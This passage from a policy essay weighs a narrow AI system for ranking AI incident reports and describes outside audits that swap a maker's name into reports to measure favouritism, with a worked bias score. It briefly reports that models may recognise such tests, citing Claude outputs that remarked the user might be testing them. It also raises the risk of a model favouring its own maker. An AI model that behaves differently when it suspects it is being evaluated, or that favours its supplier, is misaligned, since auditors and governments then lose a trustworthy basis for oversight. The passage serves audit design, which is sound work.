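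A narrow system that only classifies AI incidents would be far more realistic. The panel notes that specialised AI brings measurable benefits when the task is well defined and the data are available. Thirty countries could label the same 2,000 reports, publish their disagreements and train a small model on the result. The model couldn't draft a treaty, but it could rank incident reports to determine which ones governments see.

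#### Outside audit

Auditors can test a model for favouritism by changing one detail and seeing whether its answer changes, as Betley and colleagues did. For example, auditors could have the model rate 200 old incident reports twice, once with its maker's name in them and once with a competitor's.

Suppose the rating changes in 20 reports, and the model is more lenient towards its maker in 15 of them and harsher in five. Martorell and colleagues measure bias by subtracting the smaller group from the larger and dividing by the total, which here gives (15 − 5)/20 = 0.5. Zero would mean the changes had no overall direction, and 1 would mean every change favoured the maker. An unbiased model would favour its maker in 15 or more of 20 changes only about 2% of the time.

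This test is cheap, and a secretariat could run it before signing a contract. But it finds only the biases the auditors think to look for, and the model might recognise the test. In at least 23 of Finke and Casper's samples, the output from Claude models included a remark that the user might be testing them.

An audit also provides little evidence about versions the supplier releases later, so the contract should require notice of any change and let the auditors repeat their tests. The auditors also need to be independent of the supplier. If it chose and paid them, they would have the kind of conflict of interest that Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to rule out. Governments could pay for the audits jointly, but most lack the technical staff to judge the quality of an audit.
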